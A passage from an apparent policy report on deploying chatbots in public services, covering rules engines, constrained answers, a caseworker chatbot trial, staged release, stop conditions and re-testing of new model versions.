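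Errors within a topic also differ in severity. Assessors could mark each error as trivial, a waste of time, a loss of money, or a danger to someone's health or legal position, and the deployer could give each grade its own value of *h*. The values would be debatable, but choosing a chatbot by average accuracy amounts to giving every error the same value.

### Options between a script and a generated answer

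A public body could also combine these two chatbots by using a language model to pick among approved answers, one of the five degrees of constraint described earlier. The model may recognise unusual phrasings that an older classifier would miss, but this helps little with subjects that have no approved answer. This approach is most useful where a body already has good answers but a poor way of finding them.

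The chatbot could also quote official passages word for word. Ordinary software can check that a quotation matches its source, which is far easier than checking a paraphrase. But a quotation can leave out an exception in the next paragraph, and people who use the chatbot because they find official language difficult would get more of it. Quotation works best for short facts that depend on exact wording, such as fees and legal definitions, with a plain explanation alongside.

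A rules engine, a program that applies written conditions to the facts a person enters, is usually safer for eligibility questions. For the Alaskan affidavit, it would check all five conditions every time.

Language models have been more likely to leave out conditions of eligibility, an error that a rules engine prevents. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with models from 2024 on food assistance and Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The answers scored 40% for completeness when researchers asked for all the conditions at once, and 62% when they asked about one condition at a time. Current models would probably do much better, and the two people who scored the answers were not experts in the states' policies.

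The drawback is the work of turning policy into code and keeping the code current, especially when each state has its own rules. The researchers found that language models could help but needed detailed instructions and human review, and did better when the policy was simple. A coding mistake could give thousands of people the same wrong result, but staff can find such mistakes by running test cases with known answers.

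A chatbot and a rules engine can also work together. The model could read "I get £900 a month from my job and my son lives with me half the week", fill in the form and show the person what it had entered. The person has to confirm the entries before the engine decides, because if the model records £900 a week instead of a month, the engine will apply the rules to the wrong income.

### A chatbot for caseworkers

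Public bodies can also give a generative chatbot to staff who help the public. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues studied one from Nava, a US company that builds government technology. The chatbot finds passages in vetted sources, explains benefit programme rules in plain language and links to those sources.

In a randomised trial, 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions based on real experiences. Seeing the chatbot's answers improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average, and by more on difficult questions. If the 40% is a relative increase, a caseworker who had been right half the time would reach 70% accuracy. If it means 40 percentage points, the same caseworker would reach 90%.

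Caseworkers made modest use of the chatbot in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. Organisations that supported the chatbot and took part in training had some very active users. Four in ten respondents would have recommended it to colleagues. The overall recommendation score, which subtracts the share of unhappy respondents from the share who would recommend it, was 11, which implies that nearly three in ten were unhappy. The pilot was too small to show whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs easier.

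A trained caseworker can notice that an answer doesn't fit the client or ask about income the client forgot to mention. Chen and colleagues found that the chatbot's answers needed a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade, but this matters less when a caseworker explains them. However, busy caseworkers may accept wrong answers without opening the links, and clients still have to wait for an appointment. This option improves the help people already get but does little for those who have questions outside office hours.

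In the illustrative comparison, a staff chatbot would raise the helpline's accuracy. If accuracy rose from 54% to 90%, the scripted chatbot plus helpline would become the better choice for the public at any *h*. A body with a weak helpline might do well to try a staff chatbot before it releases a public one.

### Staged release

A deployer can release either kind of chatbot in stages and decide after each one whether to continue. The Government Digital Service spent 18 months on two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices for high-impact AI, but only if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer approves them. Under the exemption, the agency should still follow the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out where possible. OMB's rules don't apply to cities, but New York's chatbot would probably not have qualified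 for the exemption, because its "beta" was open to everyone and lasted more than two years.

The invented town with the property tax might plan its release like this:

| Stage | Who uses the chatbot | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Expert test | Tax specialists | At least 95% of 300 unseen questions answered correctly and completely, with no seriously harmful answer |
| Staff use | Helpline agents, who check answers before using them | Two months without a serious error that the agents failed to catch |
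| Limited release | 500 invited residents, on routine subjects | Two months of weekly samples within the limit |
| Full release | Everyone, with subjects added one at a time | A new expert test for each subject |

The town should settle these figures before it sees any results, because a team that has worked on a chatbot for a year will be tempted to accept whatever score it got. Alaska's court started with a standard of 100% and later narrowed what its chatbot would do, which was more honest than lowering the standard and keeping the same promises.

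Expert review is only as reliable as the marking, so two specialists should mark each answer separately, and at least one should have had no part in building the chatbot. The *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* reports that the GOV.UK Chat team measured agreement between its experts in an early test and found it high. If the town's specialists often disagree, the marking rules or the tax guidance itself may be unclear, and the accuracy figure won't mean much until someone clarifies them.

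### Stop conditions and re-testing

Under the same guidance, UK public bodies should be able to withdraw a release and return to an earlier version. They also need to decide in advance when to do so. Suppose the town's specialists mark 100 random answers every week, and the town suspends the chatbot if 10 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, the town would suspend the chatbot unnecessarily in about 3 weeks out of 100. If the rate rises to 15%, the town would suspend it within a week about 94% of the time.

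Random samples often miss rare but dangerous answers. If one answer in 1,000 is seriously harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one. The town therefore needs another test, such as putting 50 high-stakes questions to the chatbot every day. It also needs a rule that after one seriously harmful answer, the chatbot stops answering questions on that subject until staff have found the cause. In the meantime, the town needs to show residents an alternative, such as a fixed menu and the helpline's number.

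UK and US rules differ on when to test again. UK guidance calls for quantitative testing of any update. OMB requires agencies to reassess high-impact AI after a "significant modification", meaning one that alters the system's impact so much that earlier evaluations become misleading. Tessa's switch to generated answers would clearly have qualified. But an agency may not know whether a new version of a language model is a significant change until it has tested that version, so the UK guidance is safer to follow.

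A second test should compare the two versions question by question. Suppose the old model answered 270 of 300 questions correctly and the new one answers 276. The new model may have corrected 16 answers and got 10 wrong that the old model got right. If one of those 10 concerns the rule that ends the single-person discount when a partner moves in, the town should keep the old model until it has fixed the error, even though the new model has the higher score.

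The town should also keep some questions secret from the developers. OMB warns agencies that a system may do better on test data its developers have relied on than in real use. If a vendor runs the model, the town can still put its questions to the chatbot and mark the answers. But to test a new version before residents see it, the town needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes and keep the old version running until the tests are finished.
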